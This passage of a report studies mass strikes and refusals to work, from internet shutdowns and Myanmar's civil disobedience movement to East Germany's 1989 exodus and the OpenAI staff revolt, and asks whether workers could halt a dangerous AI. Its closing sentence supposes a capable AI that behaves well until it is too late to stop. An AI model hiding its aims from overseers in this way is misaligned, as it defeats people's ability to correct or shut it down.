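Governments' use of blackouts reached a record in 2025, with at least 313 in 52 countries, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026). That count includes blocks on particular platforms as well as complete cuts. The Wire reports that 75 of them continued into 2026.

Iran's most recent protests began in late December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency, and spread across the country. The government cut the internet from 8 to 25 January 2026, and again from 1 March to 26 May. Security forces killed large numbers of protesters in January, so it would be hard to isolate the blackout's effect on the shop closures, as it is in the Polish case.

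*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compared three kinds of measurement. Networks constantly announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can deliver data to, and many monitoring services watch these announcements for signs of a shutdown. In 2019 Iran withdrew some of its announcements. In 2026 between 80 and 88% of Iranian address blocks were still announced while equipment inside the country discarded the data, so monitors who watched only the announcements missed the shutdown. After each restoration, scans seemed to find about 3.6 times as many machines online as before, but most of the extra ones were false replies from a device at the country's international gateway.

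The 86-day blackout must have been obvious to Iranians themselves. When a whole network is cut, each person knows that everyone else has lost their connection too, and this shared knowledge helps people coordinate. They can infer that the government is worried, and they have no reason to wait for instructions that won't arrive. People who have agreed in advance to stop work if the network goes down could use the cut as their signal. Solidarity had something close to such a plan in December 1981 and it wasn't enough, but its members also faced tanks.

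Selective blocking gives people no sign that their messages are being blocked. When the authorities cut off Kuroń's calls about the strikes, he noticed because the line went dead mid-sentence. If they had been able to let his call through but secretly stop the message he passed on, he might have concluded that nobody in Warsaw cared. A worker whose appeal reaches only half of her colleagues sees few replies and takes this for reluctance. She becomes less sure that they will join her, and has no reason to suspect interference or send the appeal by courier.

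Selective blocking also does less economic damage. The Internet Society reports that when officials in Delhi suspended mobile internet within 1.5 kilometres of one protest site, many of a nearby tea seller's customers couldn't pay him, because most of them normally paid by phone. A national blackout disrupts payments across a whole economy. When Poland's government restored local telephone calls in January 1982, a recorded voice warned callers that their conversation was under surveillance. The secret police never had enough people to listen to every call, but callers couldn't tell whether anyone was listening to theirs. An AI that ran a telephone network could listen to all of them.

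## Myanmar's strikes since the 2021 coup

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. Within weeks several hundred thousand state employees were refusing to work for the generals, in what became known as the Civil Disobedience Movement. A similar refusal ended the German coup of 1920 in five days. In Myanmar some people have been on strike for more than five years, and Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup, is now president. The strikers managed to stop work together, but most of them could not live without pay long enough to outlast the army.

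### From the hospitals to the banks

On 2 February staff at Mandalay General Hospital announced on social media that they would not work for a military regime. Frontier Myanmar's *Teachers, students join anti-coup campaign as hospital staff stop work* reported soon afterwards that employees at nearly 100 government hospitals had stayed away, although most civil servants were still working. Teachers, railway workers, bank clerks and staff from most ministries followed. The first strikers had committed themselves publicly on Facebook, which helped make their refusal common knowledge. The movement had no central committee, so the army couldn't remove its leadership in one night, as Poland's government had done to Solidarity.

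Nobody has independently counted the strikers. In February 2021, a UN rapporteur said that three-quarters of state employees were on strike (Khoo Thwe, 2021, *Public sector strike shakes military junta*). The most detailed figures are in *Myanmar’s Civil Disobedience Movement* (2021), by the National Unity Government (NUG), a rival government that ousted members of parliament and their allies formed in April 2021. The NUG had counted 417,060 strikers by September. New Mandala, an academic website on Southeast Asia, gives a similar estimate of more than 410,000, out of about a million civil servants.

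The National Unity Government (NUG) was asking foreign governments to recognise it, so it had a reason to give high estimates of the number of strikers. Its figures for teachers also vary. It claimed that about 300,000 education staff were on strike in 2021, but a report by 19 civil society groups, Progressive Voice (2023), says the NUG's peak figure was 200,000. Estimates for the railways come from Frontier Myanmar's *Underground funding networks blossom in support of CDM*, a survey of the strikers' finances.

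| Group | Estimated strikers | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 43,367 | National Unity Government |
| Health workers | about 90% in the first month | an anonymous analyst, quoted by Progressive Voice |
| Education staff | about 300,000 of 430,000 | National Unity Government |
| Teachers | 200,000 of 450,000 | the NUG, quoted by Progressive Voice |
| Railway staff | about 90% of 30,000 | Frontier Myanmar |
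| Electricity and energy staff | 50,000 | National Unity Government |
| Bank staff | more than 6,000 | a union that bank workers formed after the coup |

The strikes stopped trains in the first week of February. On 17 February soldiers in Mandalay tried and failed to force railway staff back to work at gunpoint. A striking railway manager explained that one frightened driver would have been no use, because a train can't enter the next station without a stationmaster and people to manage the line. By 8 February almost every private bank branch had closed. More than 300 of the country's 1,200 government hospitals had reportedly shut by early March. In May, AP's *100 days in power, Myanmar junta holds pretense of control* (2021) reported that many civil servants and bank employees were still absent and that state schools were beginning to collapse.

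In *Funding Myanmar's Spring Revolution*, Abuza (2022) reports that output fell by 18% in 2021. He blames the army's violence, its economic mismanagement and the pandemic, so the strike's contribution is unknown. The strike's effect on health care is clearer. *Struggling to resume childhood vaccination during war in Myanmar* reports that the share of children who received a third dose of diphtheria vaccine fell from 84% in 2020 to 37% in 2021, after health staff walked out and the regime jailed the head of the vaccination programme.

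The Delta variant of COVID-19 reached Myanmar in mid-2021, when state hospitals were largely closed. Striking doctors treated patients secretly in homes and charity clinics, and soldiers posing as patients lured some of them out and arrested them. Other doctors returned to their hospitals because people were dying. Most of the public blamed the regime rather than the strikers, but doctors who had stopped work to hurt the generals could see that their patients were suffering first.

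### Wages, homes and bank accounts

The regime said it would pay strikers only if they promised to return to work, but the strike had disrupted the payroll too. SpaceWar reported in February 2021 that walkouts had hobbled the state bank that distributes government salaries and pensions. Some railway staff received their February wages without promising anything, if their department had sent a request to the capital. In some townships everybody was on strike, so nobody could type the request. All 105 people at one workshop went unpaid for this reason. Elsewhere, hundreds of railway staff refused to collect their wages from a government they considered illegal.

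After strikers' salaries stopped, the regime targeted their other means of support. It ordered them to repay two months' wages that the elected government had advanced to them during the pandemic. It also evicted them from state housing, where most civil servants lived. In Yangon, soldiers and police evicted about 1,000 railway workers on one day in March 2021. The NUG says the regime had evicted 295,802 people from state housing by August. That would be seven in ten strikers if the figure covered only them, so it may include their families or be too high.

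Dismissal made strikers' loss of income permanent. The regime dismissed more than 130,000 teachers, over a third of the national total, according to the Independent Research Network's *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement* (2022), which draws on more than 40 interviews with strikers, their supporters and people who stayed at work. Dismissed civil servants also lost pensions they had spent years earning. Strikers struggled to find other work because the regime sent lists of their names to passport offices and closed some businesses that employed them. Other employers turned them away to avoid trouble. Encouraging civil servants to stop work became a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

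The central bank limited withdrawals from cash machines to 500,000 kyat a day, about $350, to prevent a run on the banks. Few strikers would have noticed the limit in their own spending, since it was more than a railway worker earned in three months. But a support group that withdrew the maximum from an account could cover a month's wages for only three such workers with each day's cash.

The regime also put regulators inside the private banks, where they froze accounts that were moving money for the opposition. Courts sentenced seven people to ten years in prison for donating the equivalent of $8 to local resistance fighters. Even strikers with savings were afraid to use their bank or mobile-money accounts, because the military was searching for their transactions. Searching has since become easier because the military has combined banking, SIM-card and identity records in one system, which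 it uses to find and arrest people (Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok, 2026, *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*).

### Rice, yen and lottery tickets

At first, strikers lived on gifts. Relatives helped, a bus company housed and fed five nurses, and donors gave each of the 105 unpaid workers at the railway workshop a bag of rice and at least K80,000. One group asked members of the public to give K2,000 each. Township teams led by members of parliament registered strikers and paid some of them. The teams worked in secret because the police were looking for the organisers.

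Burmese people abroad raised a lot of money but had trouble sending it home, partly because bank clerks were on strike. A group in Tokyo solved this by giving yen to the Japanese office of a company that also had an office in Myanmar. The Myanmar office then paid the group's representatives the equivalent in kyat. No money had to cross the border, so the authorities had no bank transfer to trace.

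Donors couldn't easily tell who needed help. Support groups asked for identity documents to keep out fraudsters, but some strikers were too frightened to provide them. Donors gave to the well-known railway workshops but forgot the staff who checked tickets and maintained tracks. One engineers' group had enough money to support 300 more people but had over 600 applications. *Inspecting the Actions of Mainstream Coalition toward Civil Disobedience Movement* (2023) notes that the opposition's definition of the movement covered only government employees, so its promise of salaries didn't cover private bank clerks and garment workers.

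The NUG tried to replace donations with a regular income. Its first lottery, in August 2021, sold all 250,000 tickets and raised K500 million (about $275,000), according to DVB, a Burmese news outlet. The NUG shared this among 5,800 strikers, or about K86,000 each. It then set a target of K20 billion a month, enough to give 200,000 people K100,000 each. But the lottery relied on ordinary bank accounts, which the regime froze. By mid-2022 the lottery had raised about $8 million in total, less than the target for a single month.

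The NUG claimed to have raised $44 million from all sources by the end of June 2022, including bonds and the sale of shares in a mansion that Min Aung Hlaing had taken over. A railway worker earned K150,000 a month and an assistant surgeon K280,000, so K150,000 is a cautious figure for average pay. The calculation below uses that figure and the late-2021 exchange rate of about K1,800 to the dollar to estimate how long the money could have supported the strikers.

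| Strikers | Monthly payment to each | Monthly cost | How long $8 million lasts | How long $44 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | K100,000 | K20 billion | 3 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 200,000 | K150,000 | K30 billion | 2 weeks | 11 to 12 weeks |
| 417,060 | K100,000 | K42 billion | 1.5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 417,060 | K150,000 | K63 billion | 1 week | 5.5 weeks |

By the end of June 2022 the strike had lasted 73 weeks. The NUG could have replaced every striker's wages for less than six of those weeks, even if it had spent nothing on weapons, displaced people or its own ministries. The lottery had paid just over 10,000 people by August 2022, about 6% of the strikers registered with it. These figures exclude private donations because their total is unknown, but the donations would have had to be many times larger to change the result. The K100 million that the Tokyo group had collected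 by 20 February 2021 could have replaced one month's wages for 667 railway workers.

A much larger fund existed, but the strikers never got it. Soon after the coup, the United States froze about $1 billion that Myanmar's central bank held in New York. In Myanmar Now's *NUG says it will pay salaries of striking civil servants*, the opposition's finance minister promised to use this money to help people if the NUG got access to it. The $1 billion would have paid all 417,060 strikers K150,000 a month for more than two years, but the United States neither released it nor let the NUG borrow against it. Giving the money to the strikers would have removed the main reason they went back to work, whereas keeping it from the generals hurt them a little.

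Early supporters had not expected to need so much. *Revealing the voices of Civil Disobedience Movement* (2023) reports that people in 2021 believed the strike alone would win. A household expecting two months without wages can reasonably spend its savings and borrow from relatives. If it expected five years, it would have to plan very differently and would probably be less willing to strike.

### What the army could do without

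A factory owner loses sales when workers strike, but Myanmar's military had no sales to lose when teachers did. If the NUG's figures are right, education staff were more than 70% of the strikers, and closing the schools harmed pupils far more than it harmed the army. The strike also saved the regime money. At K150,000 a month each, the unpaid wages of 417,060 strikers come to about $35 million a month, not much less than the NUG raised in total in its first 15 months.

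The army did need electricity, and about 50,000 electricity and energy workers joined the movement. But according to the NUG, they unofficially kept the power system running and refused only to collect bills. This spared other electricity users from losing power during a pandemic and still deprived the regime of income. But these strikers had some of the strongest leverage and chose not to use most of it. Power workers who wanted to stop an AI would face the same choice if its data centres shared a grid with hospitals.

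The regime's income depended on few workers. Natural gas was its largest source of foreign currency, and foreign companies ran the offshore fields with small crews. Pipelines carried most of the gas to Thailand and China. Some oil and gas workers joined the strike, but the exports continued. When the French company TotalEnergies pulled out of its field in 2022, a Thai company took over as operator. Myanmar therefore resembled the rentier states that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The generals also had reserves overseas, which Abuza estimates at about $6 billion. Only the United States froze the portion it held.

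Boycotts reduced the government's income from the public. Many people stopped paying taxes and electricity bills, and revenue from the state lottery fell from $90 million to $48 million in a year. But the government could bear these losses more easily because it could buy fuel and weapons with gas revenue and create kyat to pay its soldiers. The resulting inflation hurt everyone who held kyat, including strikers living on their savings.

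The regime only had to replace some of the absent staff. It brought in people it trusted, and staff who had never joined the strike took on more and more work. The Independent Research Network cites an estimate that more than 150,000 strikers, over 40% of participants, had returned to work by the autumn of 2022. A university professor went back after threats of violence against her family, some of whom were too old to flee. Informers repeatedly cut off a striking government lawyer's electricity and water and stopped local shops from selling him food, until he left the country. Many returnees still opposed the regime. People called them watermelons because they were green on the outside, like an army uniform, and red on the inside, the opposition's colour. The professor, for example, secretly sent money to people still on strike.

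Strikers themselves pressured people who stayed at work. In a campaign called "social punishment", activists published personal details of soldiers' families, and some people used the campaign to justify harassing the families of civil servants who hadn't joined the strike. Most of the strikers interviewed thought this did more harm than good. It made it harder to stay at work, but it also gave people who might have helped quietly a reason to resent the movement.

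Most soldiers stayed in the army. By the end of 2022, about 7,000 police and 3,000 soldiers had defected. Even low estimates put the army's strength well above 100,000, so fewer than 3% of soldiers had left. New Mandala reported in 2021 that nobody above the rank of army major or acting police colonel had defected. Doctors and teachers had felt immediate pressure from colleagues to join the strike, but soldiers and police who defected tended to decide alone. One police investigator wanted to persuade his colleagues to come with him but feared for his family, so he told them he had COVID and needed more time at home, then went to rebel territory. His colleagues never learned that he had been ready to defect, so his departure gave none of them the confidence to follow.

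### From strike to civil war

The strike did not bring down the generals, but its defenders argue that it stopped the army from consolidating its power and provided staff for the resistance that took up arms later in 2021. Progressive Voice gives the example of Chin State, in the west, where around 70% of civil servants went on strike and the resistance controlled around 70% of the territory by 2022. Strikers there and elsewhere ran schools, clinics and local administrations. By November 2022 nearly 5,000 striking health workers were serving with resistance groups. Some police and soldiers who had defected trained the new People's Defence Forces.

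The argument is partly right, because an area is easier to hold if it already has teachers and nurses who don't work under the central government. But Chin State also had an established ethnic armed group, and strikers are safer and can stay out longer where rebels control territory. The fighting may therefore have sustained the strike as much as the strike helped it. The two also competed for money. By 2022 donors increasingly preferred to pay for weapons, and funding for strikers fell sharply.

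Work for the resistance helped some strikers stay on strike, but it was more dangerous in large organizations. An online school called Kaung For You employed hundreds of striking teachers and had more than 30,000 pupils until a data leak in July 2022 led to the arrest of its founder and over 30 other people connected with it. A much smaller network in Mon State, funded by local people and using only secure channels, supported about 700 striking teachers and health workers with relatively little interference.

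In 2023 resistance forces and ethnic armies launched an offensive that eventually brought them to the edge of Mandalay, the country's second-largest city. China then brokered truces between the military and two of the strongest ethnic armies, and the military regained ground. According to The Straits Times' *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on*, politicians who support the army won a landslide in an election widely derided by democracy monitors abroad, and made Min Aung Hlaing president in April 2026. More than 100,000 people have died in the war. Mathieson's *No Letup in Myanmar's Brutal Civil War* found in early 2026 that the army's counteroffensives had produced mixed results and that the Arakan Army was still advancing in the west. The trend looks worse for the People's Defence Forces in central Myanmar, where they fight with less help (DVB, *Surrenders and internal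 friction reported among resistance ranks in Sagaing Region*, 6 October 2026).

The regime now has far more money to pay working civil servants than the strikers' supporters have to support strikers. Since October 2025 it has paid each serving civil servant an allowance of K90,000 a month on top of salary, according to CNI News' *Additional allowance granted to civil servants and pensioners* (2025). MoeMaKa's *Myanmar Domestic News Updates* (2025) reported that a lottery supporting the strikers made a profit of just over K700 million in the 2024–25 financial year. That would cover the same allowance, without any salary, for about 650 people for a year.

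Many strikers still teach in opposition-run schools, often as volunteers. Karen News' *Calls emerge to pay wages for CDM staff involved in interim education* (2026) reports that participants at an education conference in April 2026 asked the opposition authorities to start paying these teachers regular salaries.

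## Leaving and protesting in East Germany and at OpenAI

People who won't work for a ruler can also leave. This deprives the ruler of their labor, but it can also deprive a protest of the people who would have led it. In East Germany in 1989, hundreds of thousands of people left while hundreds of thousands of others marched, and the communist government lost control within weeks. At OpenAI, more than 700 employees threatened to leave together in November 2023. They got their dismissed chief executive back within five days, and hardly any of them had to leave.

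### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave these two responses their usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, a party or a state gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit is usually simple and a person can do it alone, while voice takes more effort and tends to work only if others join in.

Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them over long distances, which should have forced them to improve. He argued that the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing customers did them little harm, and losing their critics made the managers' lives easier.

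The people who care most about an organisation's quality would often be its best critics, but they are often the first to leave. At a power plant, the engineer who could organise a stoppage may be the one with three other job offers. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that makes people stay longer than they otherwise would, which gives voice time to work. He also thought voice is stronger when the people complaining can credibly threaten to leave. So protest can suffer when leaving is too easy, but also when people can't leave and therefore can't threaten to.

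A strike combines leaving and protesting. Strikers withdraw their labor as if they had quit, but they make demands and expect to come back. Hirschman placed boycotts on the borderline between the two.

Hirschman's interest in the subject was partly personal. He had left Germany as a young man after Hitler took power, and Heins (2020) quotes him later admitting that the young emigrants left behind a badly weakened Jewish community. He didn't think effective protest would still have been possible even if they had stayed, but he suspected that *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* came from a suppressed sense of guilt.

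Leaving also achieves less if someone else can take the leaver's place. *Exit vs. Voice*, by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares investors and customers who abandon a harmful company with investors who stay and press it to change. It shows that leaving is less effective in a competitive world, and that an individual's best choice about joining a boycott can differ from what is best for society. The same should hold for workers who are easy to replace. It holds less well for a chip engineer with rare knowledge, because a company can find a new shareholder in seconds but may need years to train a new engineer.

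### An open border, then a wall

For most of East Germany's history, exit and voice worked against each other much as Hirschman's book suggested. In June 1953 about 500,000 people took part in a revolt, which Soviet troops and East German police put down. There were no more mass demonstrations for 36 years. Until the government built the Wall in 1961, people who disliked the regime could leave through Berlin, and about 2.7 million had gone to West Germany by then.

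The Wall kept the critics in, but protest didn't revive, because it was still dangerous and the government had other ways to get rid of its opponents. It expelled some and let West Germany buy the freedom of more than 33,000 political prisoners. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Julian Michel, Michael Miller and Margaret Peters, 2023) examined over 20,000 pages of emigration applications and found that officials were more likely to approve applications from active opponents, but also more likely to punish them for applying. Officials were also more likely to approve pensioners and less likely to approve professionals, whose work the state needed. An AI that controlled hiring or travel would have the same reasons to let a union organiser leave and to keep a grid engineer.

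In East Germany, applying to leave could itself be a protest. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. Hirschman calls such mixed cases "voice in pursuit of exit", a phrase he borrows from a historian of Cuban slavery. After an 1880 law gave Cuban slaves some rights, a number of them won their freedom by bringing charges against their masters instead of running away.

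### The autumn of 1989

In May 1989 Hungary began to dismantle the fence on its border with Austria. On 11 September it officially let East Germans cross, and about 15,000 crossed within three days. Thousands more climbed into the grounds of West Germany's embassy in Prague and waited there until the East German government let them go west by train. About 344,000 people, or 2% of East Germany's population, moved to West Germany that year.

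Leaving had become much easier, but it was still risky. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994) cites a survey of people who had left between August and November. Of those looking for work, 35% had not found any by the turn of the year, and 19% of the whole sample were thinking of going back.

The protests grew at the same time. People in Leipzig had met for years at St Nicholas Church on Mondays to pray for peace. On 4 September, around 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. The usual estimates are between 5,000 and 8,000 marchers on 25 September, about 70,000 on 9 October and about 120,000 a week later. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) reports that turnout peaked at over 300,000 on 6 November. The city had about 530,000 residents, though some of the marchers came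 from elsewhere.

The march of 9 October was the most frightening. Thousands of police, soldiers and militia were in the city, hospitals had prepared for casualties, and East Germany's leaders had recently praised the massacre in Beijing. That evening, loudspeakers in the city centre broadcast an appeal for calm from six well-known people, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party officials, and everyone in the streets heard it at the same time. The police held back, and nobody fired. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October, and the Wall opened on 9 November.

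Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at Leipzig who had watched the marches closely, pointed out that they contradicted Hirschman's theory. The theory predicted that exit would weaken protest, but the two had grown together. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that the relationship was more complicated than he had thought. Exit and protest had mostly been alternatives over forty years, but in 1989 they combined to bring the government down. The departures had shaken loyal citizens who had no wish to leave, and some of them finally spoke out.

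At first, the two groups wanted different things. Some demonstrators shouted "We want out", while others answered "We're staying here". A Berlin newspaper reported in September that leavers and stayers had marched separately. Activists later told Hirschman that "We're staying here" could mean "We're staying although we don't like it" or "You won't get rid of us". The government had sent its critics abroad for decades, but tens of thousands of them now refused to go.

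The marches took place after work, and most people turned up for their shifts the next day, so they were not strikes. East Germany lost labor in 1989 mainly because people left the country. Many of them were young and skilled, and some hospitals ran short of doctors and nurses.

### Why a watched population moved

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in 1989, or one for every 59 people in the country. The Stasi knew the organised opposition well. In June it counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 members, and it could probably have arrested most of them in a night, as Poland's government did with Solidarity's leaders. But these groups were too small to have organised marches of 70,000 people.

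The prayers ended at about the same time every Monday, next to the city centre, so people who wanted to protest knew where to find others without anyone arranging it. Lohmann cites research that calls Leipzig a perfect example of a focal point, an obvious place to meet when nobody can make arrangements. Friends and colleagues could decide among themselves whether to go. Personal ties helped in other towns too. The Berlin School of Economics describes research by Johannes Buggle, Max Deter and Martin Lange, who found that connections between Protestant pastors helped information and protest spread despite the surveillance.

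The economist Timur Kuran offers an explanation for why almost nobody saw the revolt coming. Kuran (1989) distinguishes people's private political preferences from those they express in public. A regime that most people hate can look unshakeable because nobody wants to be the first to oppose it openly. A small shock can then prompt a few people to oppose it, which leads others to join them, as in Granovetter's threshold model. *Now out of Never* (1991) applies this idea to eastern Europe and argues that people, by hiding their dislike of their governments, had misled everyone, including one another, about the chances of an uprising. Kuran cites a survey in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5% said they had expected it.

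Informers made this worse for both sides. People who feared informers kept quiet, so their neighbours didn't learn what they thought, and the informers had less to report. The government still had better evidence of the discontent than the discontented people did, because a research institute in Leipzig ran anonymous surveys of young people. These showed loyalty to the state falling sharply in the late 1980s, but the results were secret, and Lohmann thinks the public was largely unaware of them.

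Kuran's theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one. If people don't protest, they may be hiding their opposition or they may have none. After a government falls, people also have reason to exaggerate how much they disliked it before. The anonymous surveys are useful because they date from before the revolt. But they also suggest that private opinion had changed quite recently, so hidden opposition is only part of the explanation.

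Political scientist Susanne Lohmann argues that each of the Leipzig marches gave people who had stayed at home new information about how bad the regime was. How much they learned depended, in her view, on how far turnout exceeded expectations and on who marched. The public learns little from seeing known dissidents, who always march, and more from seeing a cautious factory worker with a family to support, because she would not have taken the risk over a minor complaint.

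In Kuran's account, people learn that others are willing to act, while in Lohmann's they also learn that the regime is worse than they had thought. Someone who already feared a misaligned AI would mainly need to know that others would act. A power worker who thought the AI was harmless would need evidence that it was dangerous, and seeing usually cautious colleagues walk out might provide it.

Lohmann also disputes the idea that self-interested people would never join a revolt. She imagines ten people, at least three of whom must take part for it to succeed. Success is worth 1 to each of them whether or not they took part. Taking part has a cost that differs from person to person, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each knows only her own. Each joins if her cost is below some cutoff *c*. It makes sense to join only if the cost is less than the chance of being decisive, which is the chance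 that exactly two of the other nine join. So the cutoff must satisfy:

36*c*²(1 − *c*)⁷ = *c*

This equation has three solutions between 0 and 1. One is *c* = 0, where nobody joins because nobody expects others to join. The other two cutoffs are about 0.036 and 0.28. The revolt succeeds about 0.5% of the time at the lower one and 57% of the time at the higher one. As with Chwe's marchers, the outcomes differ only because people have different expectations about whether others will join.

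Each person in a group of ten has a fair chance of making the difference, but that chance is tiny in a crowd of 100,000, and Lohmann concedes that such crowds are the real challenge to the theory. People may join large protests anyway because they overestimate their own influence. In late 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents, many of whom said they had believed that their participation mattered. Lohmann objects that by then they knew the revolution had succeeded, which may have affected their memories.

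The marches continued into 1991, for a total of 42, but they shrank as people stopped learning anything new from them. A strike fails if it shrinks like this, because strikers have to keep withholding labor after everyone knows how they feel. Demonstrations may help start a mass refusal to work, but they are a poor guide to how long one would last.

The government might also have survived if it had used force. Soviet tanks had rescued it in 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, left it to manage alone, which made protest less dangerous and East German officials less sure of themselves. Repression can backfire in the long run. *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* (Steinert and Dworschak, 2022) found that political imprisonment made later protest in East Germany more likely. But nobody knows whether the crowds would have kept growing after a massacre on 9 October.

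### When departures help and when they hurt

East Germany's counties differed in how many people left and how many marched, so comparing them gives better evidence on whether departures generally help protest than treating the country's revolution as a single case. The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) made this comparison in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action*. They found that counties with moderate emigration had more protest than counties with very little, but beyond a certain point, higher emigration was associated with less protest.

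They explain this by two opposing effects. When people leave, those left behind learn that others are unhappy too and that the government can't stop people from leaving. But departures also break up the groups of friends and colleagues through whom people would have organised. In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), Pfaff develops the argument and disputes the common view that a chance to leave simply suppresses protest by offering an easier alternative.

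When workers resign, the connections among a crew disappear faster than its members. In a repair crew of 50 where everyone knows everyone else, 1,225 pairs of people might talk to each other about stopping work. After five people leave, 990 pairs remain, or 81%. After 25 leave, only 300 remain, or 24%. The first few resignations might alert the others that something is wrong without breaking many connections, but a steady stream could leave behind people who hardly know each other.

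The evidence has limits. Only about 2% of East Germans left in 1989, so departures could have broken many ties only where they were concentrated, such as among young workers in certain towns. Counties with high emigration may also have differed in other ways that affected protest. The two effects may balance at a different point in other settings. In a team of six specialists, losing the two who trusted each other most could end any chance of a joint refusal.

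### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day, and three senior researchers followed. By Monday morning Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI research group.

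That day employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. About 500 had signed when it first appeared, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed by the evening. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

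In Hirschman's terms, this was voice backed by a threat of exit. It worked quickly because the employees had advantages that few other groups in this report shared. There were fewer than 800 of them, they mostly knew one another, and they could talk freely over a weekend. As in Granovetter's crowd, everyone could see the number of signatures rising. By Monday afternoon, not signing was more conspicuous than signing. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and didn't really want to work for Microsoft.

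Their skills were also scarce, so the four remaining directors could not have replaced 700 AI researchers and engineers in a month. Without these employees, OpenAI would have had little left except its name and computer files. The staff also had other jobs available, since the letter said that Microsoft had promised to hire all of them.

The promise of a job greatly reduced the risk. The worker in the earlier example, who stood to gain 5 or lose 10, had to be more than two-thirds sure of success. If an offer from Microsoft reduces the loss to 1, she needs to be only one-sixth sure, so she doesn't have to know much about what her colleagues will do.

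The employees also stood to gain financially from winning. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at a board that explained his dismissal badly, since all three gave employees a reason to protest.

A refusal to keep working on a dangerous AI would lack some of these advantages. Stopping the AI could make the employees' shares worthless, which would give all of them a reason to hope the refusal failed. This wouldn't make joining riskier for any one employee, because the shares would lose their value whether or not that employee joined. A rival AI company also wouldn't be a refuge if it was building a similar system.

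OpenAI's staff used their leverage against the board that was supposed to keep the company's conduct in check. The episode shows that indispensable workers can act together very quickly, but not what they will use that power for. If their income depended on a misaligned AI, they might act together to protect it.

The employees most worried about safety have often left one at a time, as Hirschman's theory would predict. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had come second to products. He then joined Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. Departures like his can warn the public, but the company loses an internal critic, whose research skills then benefit another company.

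### A letter and a walkout

In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their names carried some weight because they worked in the industry whose work would have to stop. But signing the letter withdrew no labor, and the signatories could go back to training models the same afternoon. They were also spread across several companies that together employ many thousands of people, whereas about nine in ten of OpenAI's staff had signed the 2023 letter.

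Lohmann's argument about turnout suggests that the letter should have been less surprising because some industry leaders were saying similar things by September. The campaign group Irreplaceable quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling for a slower pace, and two researchers who stayed at Anthropic and OpenAI while warning that AI might kill everyone. An employee risks less by agreeing with the boss than by defying him, so her signature reveals less about what she would be willing to give up.

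Irreplaceable also called a national walkout for Tuesday 20 October to demand a freeze on AI. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, mostly political and campaign groups. The only labor union among them, National Nurses United, doesn't represent the people who run power stations, data centres or chip factories. The organisers compared the walkout to the June 1982 nuclear freeze rally in New York, which drew about a million people. That rally was on a Saturday, when most people didn't have to leave work to attend.

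Boston 25 News (2026) reported that some students walked out of Northeastern University and other colleges that day, and that demonstrators went on to the Massachusetts State House, where the president of the state's largest teachers' union spoke. In Colorado, Denver7 described walkouts in Fort Collins, Golden and Denver. The Golden walkout was at an engineering college, where students made posters before travelling to a rally in Denver. Their demands included a state moratorium and limits on data centres. Neither outlet gave a turnout figure or reported that any company had stopped production.

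Earlier protests had gone much the same way. In July hundreds of people marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*. At a later protest outside Anthropic, employees walked in and out as usual. That month more than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition, but it asked for guaranteed severance pay and voluntary exit packages rather than a halt to AI.

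The letter therefore reached people who could slow AI development, but it did not ask them to show their commitment by stopping work. Although the walkout was presented as a refusal to work, most of the people described in the reports did not work on AI. Both may still matter, because demonstrations can change votes and each can show a hesitant engineer that she is not alone. But as tests of whether workers would stop an AI, they resemble the small Leipzig gatherings of early September more than the general strike of 1920.

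### Could unemployment create the movement?

*Automation and Its Discontents*, by the University of Oslo philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, proposes that labor movements use anger about lost jobs to win an international ban on advanced AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred are responding to a proposal by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to let AI accidents happen and use them to build support for a ban. They doubt that it is permissible to allow serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. Accidents are also unpredictable, companies can dismiss a small one as a fault they have fixed, and a capable AI might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

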